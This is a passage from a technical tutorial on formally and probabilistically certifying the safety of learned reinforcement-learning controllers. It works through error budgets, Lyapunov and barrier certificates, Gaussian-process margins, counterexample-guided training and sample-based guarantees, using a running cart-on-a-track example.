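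The budget covers safety but not convergence. Once the cart is within 0.25 of the middle, the rounded policy commands no shift and the cart stops. The Lyapunov condition gives the same limit. With a next-state error of e, the distance to the middle is sure to shrink only if 0.8|x| + e < |x|, or |x| > 5e, which is 0.25 for e = 0.05. Including the motor error doubles e and raises the limit to 0.5. A finer grid could shrink the earlier uncertified zone around the target, but it does not lower this limit.

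### Errors on the safe side

No ε is necessary if the approximation errs only in the safe direction. If ĝ(x) ≥ g(x) everywhere, then ĝ(x) ≤ 0 implies g(x) ≤ 0. The same idea applies to sets, but the certifier has to choose whether to over-approximate or under-approximate each one.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) verifies a learned controller that docks one spacecraft with another. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises by about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance. Speed and distance are vector lengths, which are square roots of sums of squares, but the verifier accepts only piecewise linear constraints. The paper therefore bounds each length from above and below. Let m be the largest component of a vector along any of N evenly spaced directions. The vector's length is at least m, and because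 some direction lies within an angle of π/N of the vector, the length is at most m/cos(π/N).

The check treats a state as unsafe if the upper bound on its speed reaches the limit computed from the lower bound on its distance. The states it flags include every state that breaks the limit, but also some safe ones. With eight directions, for example, the upper bound can be 8% too high, so near the target a speed of 0.185 m/s might count as a violation.

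An approximation of the docking region is safe if it lies inside the original region. The original goal is a circle with a diameter of 1 m, and the check uses a square with sides of 0.7 m. The square's corners are 0.495 m from the centre, just inside the circle, so any trajectory that reaches the square also reaches the circle. If Mandal and colleagues had used a square that enclosed the circle, the proof could have held for trajectories that stop in a corner of the square without docking.

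Dividing the state space into cells gives another one-sided approximation, often called a *state abstraction*. The certifier draws an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first can move to the second. Every real trajectory follows the arrows, but some paths along the arrows match no real trajectory. For policy A with cells of width 0.1, every arrow leads to a cell on the track, which proves safety. Proving that the cart approaches the middle is harder because the cell [0.3, 0.4] maps to [0.24, 0.32], which overlaps it. The abstraction therefore contains a path that stays in that cell forever, even though a real cart leaves within two steps.

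Mandal and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to prove docking with such a graph. Even with small cells and a controller that did dock, the graph contained cycles, especially near the docking region at speeds close to zero, so they used a certificate function instead. In the cart example, smaller cells move the false cycles closer to the middle but don't remove them.

Sometimes the policy itself receives only an abstraction of the state. If a sensor reports the cart's position to the nearest half metre, the reading is off by at most 0.25 metres, and policy A's action changes by at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The certifier can add this to the budget as another representation error. A steep policy would need a much larger margin for the same sensor.

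### One step or many

The error budget includes each error only once, even though the cart may run for thousands of steps. Once is enough because the invariance check starts again at each step, from whichever state in S the errors have pushed the cart to. A prediction of a particular trajectory has no such reset, so errors can accumulate from step to step.

Let E_t be the largest possible distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps. Suppose that the model mispredicts each single step by at most e and that its closed-loop map has Lipschitz constant L. The next prediction starts from a state that is already off by up to E_t, so

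E_{t+1} ≤ L E_t + e.

Starting from E₀ = 0 and adding up the terms e, Le, L²e and so on gives

E_T ≤ e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1.

For e = 0.05, L = 1.2 and T = 10, the bound is about 1.3. The edge of the track is only 1 from the middle, so even a predicted position in the middle no longer guarantees that the cart is on the track.

The result depends heavily on L. Composing Lipschitz constants gives L = 1.2 for policy A, but the true value is 0.8. With the true value, the bound is 0.22 after ten steps and never exceeds 0.25, however long the run. A loose constant requires only a somewhat finer grid in a one-step check, but over many steps it makes a bounded error appear to grow without limit.

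Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, predict several steps ahead with a learned model and keep track of the error as they go. They enclose the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid. To obtain the next one, they linearise the known part of the dynamics at the centre, apply the linear map to the ellipsoid, and enlarge the result by

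βσ + ½L_∇ ℓ² + L_g ℓ.

Here βσ bounds the learned model's error at the centre, and ℓ measures the extent of the ellipsoid. The term with L_∇, the Lipschitz constant of the known part's gradient, bounds the error from linearisation. The term with L_g bounds the error from evaluating the unknown part of the dynamics only at the centre. Larger ellipsoids therefore need larger margins, which make the next ellipsoid larger still.

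They found that the ellipsoids can quickly become unreasonably large if the plan is a fixed list of actions, which leaves out the corrections a controller would make later. Their plans therefore include a feedback term that pulls the state back toward the centre. For the cart, L is 1 with ten fixed shifts, and the error bound grows to 0.5. With policy A's feedback of −0.2x, L is 0.8 and the bound reaches only 0.22.

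The ellipsoids also have to stay small for only a few steps, because Koller and colleagues require each plan to end inside a set where a given backup controller keeps the system safe. Their method therefore still depends on an invariant set, which someone has to establish in advance.

### Calibrated models

When the dynamics are unknown, β and σ usually come from a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that, given some measurements of a function, returns a mean prediction μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) at every input z. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them. For dynamics, z contains both the state and the action. The model is *well calibrated* if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

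‖f(z) − μ(z)‖ ≤ βσ(z) for every z in the region.

In this version, the probability is that the inequality holds for all states at once, so βσ can serve as ε in the rule above. A weaker version says only that the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each z separately. Under that version, the inequality could fail at some z in every case, as long as the z where it fails varies from case to case.

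The stronger version requires an assumption about the unknown part of the dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that its norm in a certain function space is at most B. The space depends on the Gaussian process's *kernel*, a function that specifies how strongly values at different inputs are related, and the norm is larger for functions that vary more sharply. They then use

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

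where s describes the measurement noise and γ measures how much the data can reveal about functions of this kind. B plays the same part as a Lipschitz constant. A narrow bump between two measurements has a large norm, and only the assumed value of B excludes it. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) points to a newer bound that tolerates some errors in the model's specification. (Whether calibration holds in practice is a matter for a later section.)

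### The 2017 theorem and the pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues combined a calibrated model with a grid check of the Lyapunov condition. Let v be the Lyapunov function and let L_v, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of v, the true dynamics and the policy. At each grid state x, the model gives an upper bound on the next value of v:

u(x) = v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v βσ(x, π(x)).

The theorem asks for u(x) < v(x) − L_Δv τ at every grid state with v(x) ≤ c, where

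L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

If the model is well calibrated, then with probability at least 1 − δ the whole set with v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction. By calibration, the true next value of v at each grid state is at most u(x), so v decreases there by more than L_Δv τ. The constant L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v bounds how fast this decrease can vary between states, with the first term covering the next value of v and the second covering the current value. The grid lemma then extends the decrease to the states between grid points.

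The cart's budget used the Lipschitz constant of the approximation and needed an error bound at every state. The theorem instead uses a Lipschitz constant L_f for the true dynamics, so it needs the confidence intervals only at the grid states, although all of them have to hold at once. Applying the theorem therefore requires knowing L_f even though the dynamics are partly unknown.

For policy A with v(x) = x², the constants L_v = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.2 give L_Δv = 4.4, while the true value is 0.72. With τ = 0.05, the grid margin is 0.22, and a model error of 0.05 adds another 0.1. The actual decrease is 0.36x², so only states with |x| above 0.94 pass. A finer grid can lower this threshold only to 0.53, where the model margin alone equals the decrease. Using the local slope of v instead of L_v lowers it further to 0.25, the limit found earlier.

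No state close enough to the target can pass by itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that already stabilises the system in a small set around the target, and they count its states as passed from the start. Their algorithm then repeats a cycle:

1. Improve the policy, with a penalty for states that fail the check.
2. Find the largest c for which all grid states with v(x) ≤ c pass.
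3. Among the state-action pairs that are sure to lead back into this set, choose the one about which the model is least certain.
4. Drive the system there, measure the next state and update the model.

Each measurement lowers σ, which lowers the margin and lets the certified set grow. An idealised version of the method has two proven guarantees. The measurements it selects never take the system out of the true region of attraction, with probability at least 1 − δ. After finitely many measurements, it also explores at least as much as a comparison method that knows the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy.

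The practical version was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum with too little torque to recover from large angles. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units. The value function served as the Lyapunov function. The pendulum never fell during training, and after 50 measurements the certified set had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction.

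In this experiment they set β to 2, because the theoretical value was too conservative for efficient learning. They write that the confidence then holds per state, not jointly over the state space. The theorem therefore does not apply. For a normal distribution, two standard deviations cover about 95%, so even if the model's distribution is right, the true value should lie outside the interval at about one state in twenty. The evidence that the pendulum's certified set was correct comes from comparing it with the true region, which is possible in a simulator but usually impossible on a real machine.

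### A safeguard for any learning agent

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, apply the same kind of margins to a safeguard that corrects an agent's actions. Their certificate, a *safety index* φ, is at most zero on the safe side. For a robot arm near a wall it is

φ = d_min − d − kḋ,

where d is the distance to the wall, ḋ is its rate of change and k is a positive constant. The safeguard changes the agent's action as little as possible while keeping an upper bound U on the next value of φ below max(φ − η, 0). Here η is a fixed positive decrease, and U includes the model margin L_φ βσ.

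This works only if such an action exists at every state. Zhao and colleagues prove that it does if, at each grid state, some action satisfies

U < max(φ − η, 0) − L_φ L_f τ − L_φ τ − 2L_φ βσ̃.

The terms with τ alone are the familiar grid margins for the next and current values of φ. The last term, which is new, allows for the model being less certain between grid states than at them, and σ̃ bounds the difference.

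They write that the extra margins vanish as τ goes to zero. This is clear for the two grid margins, but the formula for σ̃ contains τ multiplied by the number of grid states. With four state variables, halving τ multiplies that number by about 16, so this product grows. A finer grid may therefore raise the last margin, and the certifier has to calculate it for each grid.

For an arm with two joints and four state variables, the search began at τ = 0.5 and stopped at τ = 0.174, with 2,516 measured transitions and k = 2.54. In the test, every sampled state had a safe action with k = 2.54, but many had none with an arbitrarily chosen k of 0.1. The example assumes known Lipschitz constants and noise-free measurements.

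The paper states calibration for each state and action separately, and its final theorem guarantees only that if φ ≤ 0 now, then φ ≤ 0 at the next step with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 1%, adding up the risk over steps leaves no guarantee after 100 steps, and the arm's simulation lasted 2,000. Some of the error bounds the paper cites for choosing β hold for all states at once, and with one of these, the 99% probability would apply to the whole run.

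Gaussian processes become slow with many measurements, so Zhao and colleagues switched to a deep-learning approximation for larger tasks. They acknowledge that the error bound no longer holds, so the guarantee doesn't either. The agent still committed only about 1% as many violations as an agent without a safeguard. This is useful evidence of average behaviour, but it doesn't provide a value for ε.

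### Checking a policy on sampled models

A certifier can also replace the confidence interval with a set of complete models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) draws M functions from a Gaussian process, each a possible version of the dynamics, and requires the policy to satisfy the constraint on every one. With enough functions, at least one very likely lies within ζ of the true dynamics at every state and action. The certifier doesn't need to know which one, because the policy satisfies the constraint on all of them. The representation-error rule then applies with that function as the approximation.

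Their constraint limits the expected total cost over T steps to d. On each sampled model they impose the stricter limit d − Δ, with

Δ = ζ √n T² C/σ_w,

where n is the number of state variables, C is the highest cost of one step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the random noise in the dynamics. This margin grows with T², whereas the earlier bound on prediction error grew with Lᵀ. The noise is responsible for the difference. If two models predict next states that are close together compared with σ_w, the noise makes their outcomes almost indistinguishable. The chance of telling them apart is at most about ζ√n/σ_w per step, and it arises T times. Each time, the cost can change by at most TC. The paper notes that a version of the proof based on Lipschitz constants would bring the exponential growth back.

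Even so, the margin can be demanding. For 100 steps, four state variables, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, keeping Δ at 1 requires ζ = 0.000005. The number of sampled functions grows exponentially as well, roughly as

M ≈ ln(1/δ) · exp(n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where φ(ζ) here measures how rarely a random function from the process stays within ζ of zero. If the bracket B²/2 + φ(ζ) equals 5 and n is 4, a confidence of 95% takes about 1.5 billion functions. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case bound and report that far fewer were enough in practice, but a run with fewer functions does not have the proved guarantee.

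In the paper's simulated pendulum and cart-pole experiments, a baseline that enforced the constraint only on the model's mean prediction, with no allowance for model error, violated it in both tasks. The sampled version stayed within the limit throughout training. On a real remote-controlled race car, a variant with an ensemble of neural networks also kept its cost within the limit. The theorem covers only the Gaussian-process version. Both versions constrain cumulative cost, and the paper lists state-wise safety as future work.

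### ε-universal policy classes

The symbol ε also appears in a result about policy networks that sounds like a state-wise margin. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, study policies that choose actions at random, with a probability density π(a|s) over actions a in state s. They call a family of policies π_θ *ε-universal* if for every policy π there are parameters θ with

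∫ |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| da ≤ ε at every state s.

This bound holds at every state, but it limits how much the probabilities of actions differ, not how much the actions themselves differ. With ε = 0.01, the approximation may give a probability of 0.005 to an action that the original policy never takes. In the running example, that action could be a shift of 0.5 to the right from the edge of the track. Two policies that always command 0.200 and 0.201 are practically the same for the cart, yet their distributions are as far apart as this measure allows. The certifier gets no usable bound on the next state in either case.

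Paternain and colleagues use ε to answer a different question. Training with Lagrange multipliers solves a substitute problem, the dual, whose optimal value can differ from that of the original constrained problem. They prove that with an ε-universal family, the dual value D lies between P and

P − (R + ‖λ‖₁) ε/(1 − γ),

where P is the best value over all policies that meet the constraints, R bounds the reward, γ is the discount factor and λ contains the multipliers of a slightly tightened problem. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most R + ‖λ‖₁. It measures how much reward the limited policy family might cost, for constraints on discounted totals.

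Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best values attainable under a cumulative constraint and under a limit on the probability of any violation. When they extend this comparison to ε-universal families, ε again enters as an error in the value. (Approximate linear programming, where a few fixed functions stand in for the value function, has its own approximation error, and a later section covers the sampling of its constraints.)

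The definition also guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and training may find others. A state-wise margin needs a bound on the difference in actions at every state for the parameters that the machine will run.

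## Training the policy until the check passes

When a check fails, the verifier usually returns either a state where the condition fails, such as x = 0.95 for policy B, or a list of cells where it could not prove the condition. The certifier can add the failing states to the training data, or add the verifier's bounds on the cells to the loss.

Every change to the policy invalidates earlier proofs, so the guarantee must come from checking the final version. If that check is sound, the guarantee holds regardless of how the policy was produced, even if training never converged.

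### The counterexample-guided loop

The standard procedure alternates between training and verification:

1. Choose a set of sample states, at random or on a grid.
2. Train until g(x) ≤ −m at every sample, for some margin m > 0, for example by minimising the sum of max(0, g(x) + m).
3. Run a sound verifier on the whole region.
4. If it finds a state with g(x) > 0, add that state to the samples and return to step 2.
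5. Stop when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

Training can adjust the policy, the certificate or both. In the best-documented examples, the controller is already fixed and training adjusts only the certificate, but the steps are the same when training adjusts the policy.

The margin in step 2 matters because a condition that only just holds at the samples probably fails nearby. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, found that a loss that gives no credit for margin stops improving the network as soon as the samples pass. The verifier then easily finds counterexamples, and the loop needs many rounds. They added a small credit for margin and capped it so that training could not increase the margin on one condition at the expense of the others.

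In continuous time, the barrier function B must not increase where B(x) = 0, but random samples almost never fall exactly on that boundary. The original loss therefore used samples in a narrow belt around it. Training could lower this loss by reshaping B until the belt contained no samples. To prevent this, the revised loss rewards samples that lie in the belt and satisfy the condition.

Peruffo and colleagues report that their loop was up to a hundred times faster than existing methods and needed as little as a thousandth of the data. One of those methods restarted training on the same data after a failed check.

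### Three rounds for a Lyapunov function

The example of Abate and colleagues, where the third network passed after two counterexamples, is small enough to see why the samples were misleading. The system has two state variables, with rates of change

ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y,

and V must be positive and decreasing everywhere in a disc of radius 100 except at the centre. The network has two hidden units that square their inputs, so

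V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

Training adjusts the four weights w₁ to w₄. V cannot be negative, so training mostly has to make it decrease. One function of this form is V = x² + ky², whose rate of change is −2x²(1 − y) − 2ky². When y is above 1, the first term is positive, and k must be large enough for the second term to outweigh it. The largest k is needed at the edge of the disc near y = 2, where it has to be about 2,500. With k = 2,000, V increases only in two slivers around (95, 2) and (−95, 2), which make up about 0.1% of the disc. A random sample of 500 states would probably miss both.

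On the same system, the loop took longer on larger regions when the network had two hidden units. It took 0.06 seconds for a disc of radius 10, 3.7 seconds for radius 100 and 48 seconds for radius 200, and it timed out at radius 500. A network with 50 hidden units succeeded at radius 500 in 12 seconds. Adding a second hidden layer made the results worse, and all five two-layer networks timed out at radius 200 and above.

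### When the loop ends and how it stalls

Abate and colleagues don't guarantee that their loop terminates, but it must terminate under two extra assumptions. The first is that training always reaches the margin m at every sample, and the second is that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every candidate. Since g is at most −m at an old sample and above zero at a new counterexample, the two states are more than m/L apart. A bounded region can hold only finitely many states that far apart. On the cart's track, with L = 13.3 and m = 0.2, there can be at most 133 counterexamples. This limit grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the size of a Lipschitz grid does.

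Either assumption can fail. Gradient descent may get stuck before it reaches the margin, or the policy may be too simple to satisfy the constraint at all. Lyapunov conditions cannot hold with a fixed margin near the target, so the offset of 0.01 that Abate and colleagues use in their loss helps training but does not provide the margin m that the argument requires.

Even a loop that must end can waste many rounds on neighbouring states. Suppose the reward favours policy B's bump, so training moves the bump instead of flattening it. After the verifier returns 0.95, training shifts the peak slightly left to 0.929, and the policy then satisfies the condition at 0.95 and at all 21 grid states. The verifier returns 0.929, and training moves the peak to 0.973. Once 0.973 is also in the sample, the bump no longer fits anywhere between 0.9 and 1, but it can move to the gap between 0.8 and 0.9, where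 the process starts again. The bump becomes harmless only when its peak is at 0.625 or further left.

Abate and colleagues saw such runs of nearby counterexamples when they added only one or two states at a time, so they now add 20 random states from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. Some of these states may already satisfy the condition, which is harmless because the final check still covers the whole region. They stop the process after 100 rounds or if a verification takes more than 30 seconds.

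### Exchange policy optimisation

The loop above never removes a sample, so each round of training has more constraints than the last. The exchange algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also discards constraints that no longer matter. It applies to their setting of one limit per location, where the expected total cost J_y(π) at location y must not exceed u_y. Starting from a few locations, each round does the following:

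1. Look for any location where the current policy exceeds the limit by more than a tolerance η. If there is none, stop.
2. Add that location to the active set.
3. Find the policy with the highest reward that meets the limits in the active set.
4. Drop every location whose Lagrange multiplier is zero.

Older exchange methods look for the worst violation in each round, which is itself a hard optimisation problem, but this one only needs to find a violation above η. A zero multiplier means the constraint is not limiting the reward at the current solution, so the algorithm can drop it. A dropped constraint could be violated again later, but the algorithm can't cycle because, under the paper's assumptions, the reward falls in every round.

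The size of that fall gives a limit on the number of rounds. The new policy satisfies a constraint that the old one exceeded by more than η. If L bounds how fast each J_y changes with the policy's parameters θ, the parameters must have moved by more than η/L. Zhang and colleagues assume that the Lagrangian (the negative reward plus the weighted constraint violations) has curvature of at least μ around the old solution. Moving by η/L then costs at least μη²/(2L²) in reward. The reward starts no higher than J_max, its best value without constraints, and never falls below J*, its best value under all the constraints. The number of rounds K therefore satisfies

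K ≤ 2L²(J_max − J*)/(μη²).

With L = 1, μ = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 and η = 0.01, the limit is 200,000 rounds. Halving η quadruples this limit. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 150 rounds for the ship and 400 for the crop-spraying aircraft.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each round finds an optimal policy for its active set.
- The parameters stay bounded.
- The Lagrangian is twice continuously differentiable, with positive curvature in every direction around each solution.
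- Each new solution lies in the neighbourhood of the old one where that curvature holds.

These are strong assumptions for neural networks. A ReLU network can't satisfy the third, because rescaling a unit's weights can leave the policy unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The experiments use tanh networks, which avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues defend the fourth assumption by pointing out that common training algorithms limit the size of each update. But a limited update may stop short of the optimum that the first assumption requires, and the implementation runs only five training iterations per round.

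The active sets rarely exceeded 10 locations in the ship task and had at most about 5 in the field, where the finest fixed grid had 10,000. Zhang and colleagues report that the final policies met the limits everywhere while earning competitive reward. The fixed-grid baseline used a different training algorithm, so the choice of constraints may not explain the whole difference.

The theorem allows violations of up to η. In the ship task, η is 0.01 and the strictest pollution limit, at the centre of the reserve, is 0.02, so a policy could exceed that limit by 50% and still pass. Training and checking against u_y − η would remove this allowance, provided that some policy meets the tighter limits. The limit at the centre would then be 0.01.

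The stopping test is a second gap between the theorem and the implementation. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds any violation above η, but the implementation estimates each J_y from sampled trajectories and evaluates it on grids of 8, 16, 24 and 32 points per side. If the largest value on a grid is within η of the limit, a local search starts from the point where that value occurs. The finest grid has 1,024 locations, fewer than the 2,500 in the finest baseline grid for the ship. A location between its points can receive up to 41% more pollution than the nearest grid point.

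The same search over the cart's states would find policy B's bump, because the 32-point grid contains 0.935. With η = 0.1 or less, it would miss a bump of the same height but half the width, because the largest g on any of the grids would be −0.11 and the local search would never start. A certifier can keep the exchange rule for training and replace the stopping test with a sound verifier.

### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

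Training can also minimise a sound upper bound on g over each cell instead of the values of g at samples. If the loss is the sum of max(0, bound) over cells that cover the region, a loss of zero proves the condition.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a barrier function B for continuous-time systems this way. Their loss has three parts. The first is positive unless B's lower bound over the unsafe set is above zero, and the second is positive unless its upper bound over the starting set is at most zero. The third covers the boundary B(x) = 0, where B must decrease along the system's motion. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so before each update the program splits the state space, discards pieces that provably contain no boundary point and bounds B's rate of change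 on the rest.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, each from ten random initialisations, and every run produced a valid certificate. On an eight-variable linear system, training took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample-guided loop, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of its runs. Set-based training was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems, but on one with exponential terms it took 19 seconds, while FOSSIL took 0.1. The networks were very small, and the researchers matched the architecture to each system. With other architectures, training failed in every run on some of the same systems.

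The method trains only the certificate. Training a policy against such bounds can also reduce reward, because a loose bound rules out some safe policies. Let H be the height of policy B's bump, and suppose the reward favours a tall bump. Interval arithmetic on the cell [0.9, 1] gives F(x) ≤ 0.8 + 2.5H, so the loss reaches zero only when H is at most 0.08, even though the cart stays on the track for any H up to 0.24.

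| Region to certify | Check | Largest H that passes |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | Intervals, one cell on [0.9, 1] | 0.08 |
| [−1, 1] | Intervals, four cells on [0.9, 1] | 0.135 |
| [−1, 1] | Exact maximum | 0.24 |
| [−0.9, 0.9] | Intervals, one cell | no limit |

An engineer can therefore accept less reward, use more computation for the check, or certify a smaller region. If the cart never needs to enter the outer tenth of the track on each side, the engineer can leave those parts out of the certified region and keep the bump as it is.

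### Verified safety for a limited number of steps

A guarantee weaker than invariance may be enough for a task of known length. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train policies that are provably safe for the first K steps from every state in a given starting region. They assume a known ReLU network describes the dynamics, so a proof for the physical system would need a margin for the network's error.

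Wu and colleagues use a loss that combines the reward, the violations in simulated runs and α,β-CROWN's bounds on the states the system can reach. They start training with a short horizon and lengthen it, storing the starting states that violated or nearly violated the constraint earlier in training. Lengthening the horizon one step at a time can lead to a dead end. For example, a drone may be safe for k steps but end up close to an obstacle and flying toward it, so that no action prevents a crash at step k + 1. They therefore extend the horizon by several steps at once. To save memory, they also divide a long horizon into stages and use the bounds at the end of one stage as the starting region for the next.

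If the program can't verify one policy over the whole starting region, it keeps that policy for the part it did verify. It groups the remaining states by the kind of violation, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and trains a separate copy of the policy for each group. At run time, the starting state determines which policy to use. Lane following needed one policy, and the planar quadrotor with fixed obstacles needed four.

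| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best baseline, steps | Reward | Best baseline, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

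The baselines are other safe reinforcement learning methods, and the best one differs between columns. The extra verified steps reduced reward only slightly, except in lane following. There, the baseline with the highest reward was already verifiable for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region. Wu and colleagues' policy was verifiable from the whole region but received 44% less reward. The two policies come from different algorithms, so covering the last 0.2% may not account for the whole difference in reward.

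Episodes last 500 steps, but the proofs cover at most the first 80. The evidence for the remaining steps is empirical. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states per task and found no violations over full episodes. They call the guarantee's finite horizon a key limitation. The guarantee extends to all later times if every trajectory is back inside the starting region after K steps, because the same proof then applies again. A drone that flies to a distant goal does not return, and if obstacles move, their motion would also have to repeat.

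### Projecting onto a policy that is easy to verify

The methods so far verify either a neural network policy or a system whose controller is fixed. REVEL, introduced in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), avoids verifying the network. It pairs a neural policy f with a simpler policy called a *shield*, which is linear on each of a few pieces of the state space. A verifier proves that an invariant set φ is safe under the shield. At each step, a monitor computes every next state that f's action could lead to under a worst-case model. If they all lie in φ, the system takes f's action; otherwise it takes the shield's.

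In this example, policy B is f, policy A is the shield and φ is the whole track. At x = 0.95, policy B would send the cart to 1.26, so the monitor substitutes policy A's action and the cart moves to 0.76. With an exact model, the monitor intervenes only when x is between 0.9305 and 0.9722, and the combination is safe on the whole track without retraining.

REVEL improves both policies in a cycle. It first copies the shield into a neural network and improves the network by ordinary policy gradients, with the monitor and shield active. It then projects the result back onto the simple class by fitting a new piecewise linear shield that imitates the combined policy. To keep the fit safe, REVEL verifies a box of parameter values at once, takes a gradient step, moves the parameters back into the box if they left it, and then verifies a new box. For the cart, every policy u = −kx with k between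 0 and 2 keeps the track invariant, so training could move k freely in that range. The least-squares fit to policy B over the track is k = 0.17, which is safe but loses policy B's bump.

Because the monitor is always active, every policy used during training is also safe, provided that the worst-case model is right. DDPG and CPO, two common algorithms without this protection, each violated the constraint in eight of ten benchmarks. CPO averaged 9,906 violations per training run on a pendulum. REVEL performed as well as or better than DDPG on seven benchmarks. It also outperformed a version of itself with a fixed shield on four, which suggests that an overly cautious shield can hinder learning.

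Updating the shield took 87% of the training time on average in eight of the benchmarks. In the slowest benchmark, shield updates took almost eight hours and network updates took 72 minutes. Anderson and colleagues also had to supply a safe starting policy and build a piecewise linear worst-case model by hand for each system. In 2020, the verifiers they tried could not verify any of their networks within half an hour. Faster verifiers have since made it practical to check networks directly for some small systems, which weakens the case for a separate shield there.

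### Finding out why a check failed

Retraining the policy helps only if the policy is at fault. The certificate may be unsuitable, the verifier's bounds may be too loose, or the set may include states that no policy could keep safe. If the verifier returns a state x, three tests help to tell these cases apart:

1. **Evaluate the exact condition at x.** If it holds, the state is an artefact of a solver tolerance or a loose bound, and the certifier should tighten the check.
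2. **Try other actions at x.** If no available action satisfies the barrier inequality, no policy can pass with this h. In the braking task, for example, h = −d fails this test when the car is about to hit the obstacle. The certifier needs a different h or a smaller set.
3. **Simulate the policy from x.** If the run breaks the safety constraint, the policy is unsafe from that state and needs retraining, unless the state lies outside the region where the system will operate.

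If the run stays safe, the certificate may be too demanding. For example, a policy that never moves the cart fails the Lyapunov condition with V(x) = x² but passes the barrier condition with h(x) = |x| − 1. (A finite simulation alone can't show that the policy is safe, so the certifier still needs some certificate that passes.)

If the verifier neither finishes nor returns a state, the certifier can compare the upper bound on g with the highest value found by search. For policy C on the single cell [0.9, 1], interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1.05, while the true maximum is −0.2. A gap that large suggests that the bounds are loose, and splitting the cell solves the problem. If the search finds values just below zero, the policy has almost no slack, so retraining with a larger margin will probably help more than a finer check.

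When the bounds are part of the loss, a training run that never reaches zero loss is harder to interpret, because either loose bounds or too simple a network can cause the failure. Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and the cell size separately. On a polynomial system with three variables, a network with one hidden layer failed in all ten runs with the coarsest cells and succeeded in all ten with finer ones, so the loose bounds had caused the failures. On the system with exponential terms, the simplest network failed at every cell size. Larger networks also failed with the two coarser cell sizes but succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs with the two finer ones, so that system needed both a more flexible certificate and tighter bounds.

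## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Proving safety for every state can take too much computation. The check for the robot arm with eight state variables took 9.5 hours, and more variables would multiply the work. Random testing takes much less computation because the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the policy network. However, the resulting guarantee holds only with some probability, and "probability" can mean three different things here.

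### Confidence, violation measure and risk per run

The *confidence* of a test is the probability, over the random draw of test states, that it rejects a policy that it should reject. The *violation measure* of a policy is the share of states at which the condition fails. The *risk per run* is the probability that a run becomes unsafe at some point, given a random start and any randomness in the dynamics.

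Policy B has a violation measure of 2.1%. Its risk per run is 2.5% if the cart is equally likely to start anywhere on the track, and zero if the cart always starts within 0.9 of the middle.

The last two numbers can be much further apart. Suppose policy D is the same as policy A, except that it shifts the cart by 1.1 metres whenever the cart is within a millimetre of the middle. Its violation measure is only 0.1%. But policy A's rule brings the cart within a millimetre of the middle in at most 31 steps from anywhere on the track, and policy D then moves it off the track, so the risk per run is 100%.

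### The bound from clean samples

Suppose the condition fails on a share V of the states. One random state misses the violation with probability 1 − V, so N independent states all miss it with probability (1 − V)ᴺ. If V is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. The certifier therefore chooses N so that

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

A policy with a violation measure above ε then passes with probability at most β. For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, the test needs 1,375 samples. Policy B would pass this test about once in four trillion attempts.

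Lowering ε requires far more additional samples than raising the confidence, 1 − β. With ε at 1%, lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of samples, to 2,750. With β at 10⁻⁶, lowering ε from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the number by a hundred, to about 138,000.

β is not the probability that a policy which passed is a bad one. If every policy that a company tests violates the condition on 2% of states, every policy that passes is bad, however small β is.

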